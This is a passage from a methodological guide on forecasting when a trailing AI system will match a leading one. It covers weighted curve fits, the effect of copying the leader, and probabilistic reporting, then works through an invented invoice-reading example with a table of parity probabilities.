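5. Fit several shapes of curve, including a damped one, and weight them by how well they did in hindcasts over the same distance as the forecast. Don't give the winner all the weight. Castle and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change from one part of the data to another, and combinations did well in the M4 competition.

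6. Allow for copying. A follower that depends on the leader's work will slow down as it gets close.

7. Report the probability of parity by several dates, and the probability that it never happens. A single date hides the long delay that follows if the closing rate is slightly lower than expected.

8. Write down what observation would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers of this kind for policy, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. A trigger chosen in advance makes it harder to explain away a failed forecast.

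### The procedure applied to two invented systems

Suppose two AI systems read invoices. The leader misreads 10% of them, down from 15% a year ago, and the follower misreads 20%, down from 40%. The forecaster defines parity as the follower making at most 1.2 times as many errors as the leader on the same 20,000 new invoices. Near parity, each system will still make about a thousand errors, which is enough to measure the ratio fairly well.

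The follower catches up in seven months if accuracy keeps rising in straight lines, by 20 percentage points a year for the follower and 5 for the leader. It takes 21 months if error rates keep falling by the same percentages, with the follower halving its errors every year and the leader cutting its errors by a third. The follower changed its training method just over a year ago, so the forecaster leaves out all the follower's scores from before the change.

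The follower also trains on the leader's outputs. Suppose this copying accounts for two thirds of its current progress on the logarithmic scale, and that this contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two systems. In the copying model from the section on moving leaders, the follower's error rate then settles at 1.3 times the leader's, so the follower never passes the test.

Suppose hindcasts and judgment lead to weights of 10% for the straight lines, 60% for constant percentage falls and 30% for copying. The straight lines get little weight partly because they imply that the follower will stop making errors within a year. The table assumes that the closing rate is about twice its standard error for the constant falls and nearly three times for the straight lines. For simplicity, the copying row ignores noise.

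| Model | Weight | Parity within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines in accuracy | 10% | 89% | 98% | 99% | Under 1% |
| Constant percentage falls in errors | 60% | 6% | 59% | 91% | 2% |
| Two thirds copying | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weighted total | | 12% | 45% | 64% | 31% |

The chance of parity passes 50% after about two years and three months. A buyer considering a one-year contract with the leader can mostly ignore the follower. A buyer considering a five-year contract probably can't, although the follower has about a one in three chance of still being behind when the contract ends.

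The weights are the least certain part of this forecast, so the most useful triggers for revising it are observations that would change them. After six months, the follower should make 1.73 times as many errors as the leader if errors keep falling by constant percentages, and 1.77 times as many if the follower relies on copying. Even a test on 20,000 invoices is too small to distinguish those figures. After a year the ratios are 1.50 and 1.62, and the test is just about large enough to distinguish them. A ratio above 1.6 at that point should shift weight towards copying. The forecaster should also redo the forecast if the leader begins to halve its errors every year, because the gap on the logarithmic scale would then stop closing.
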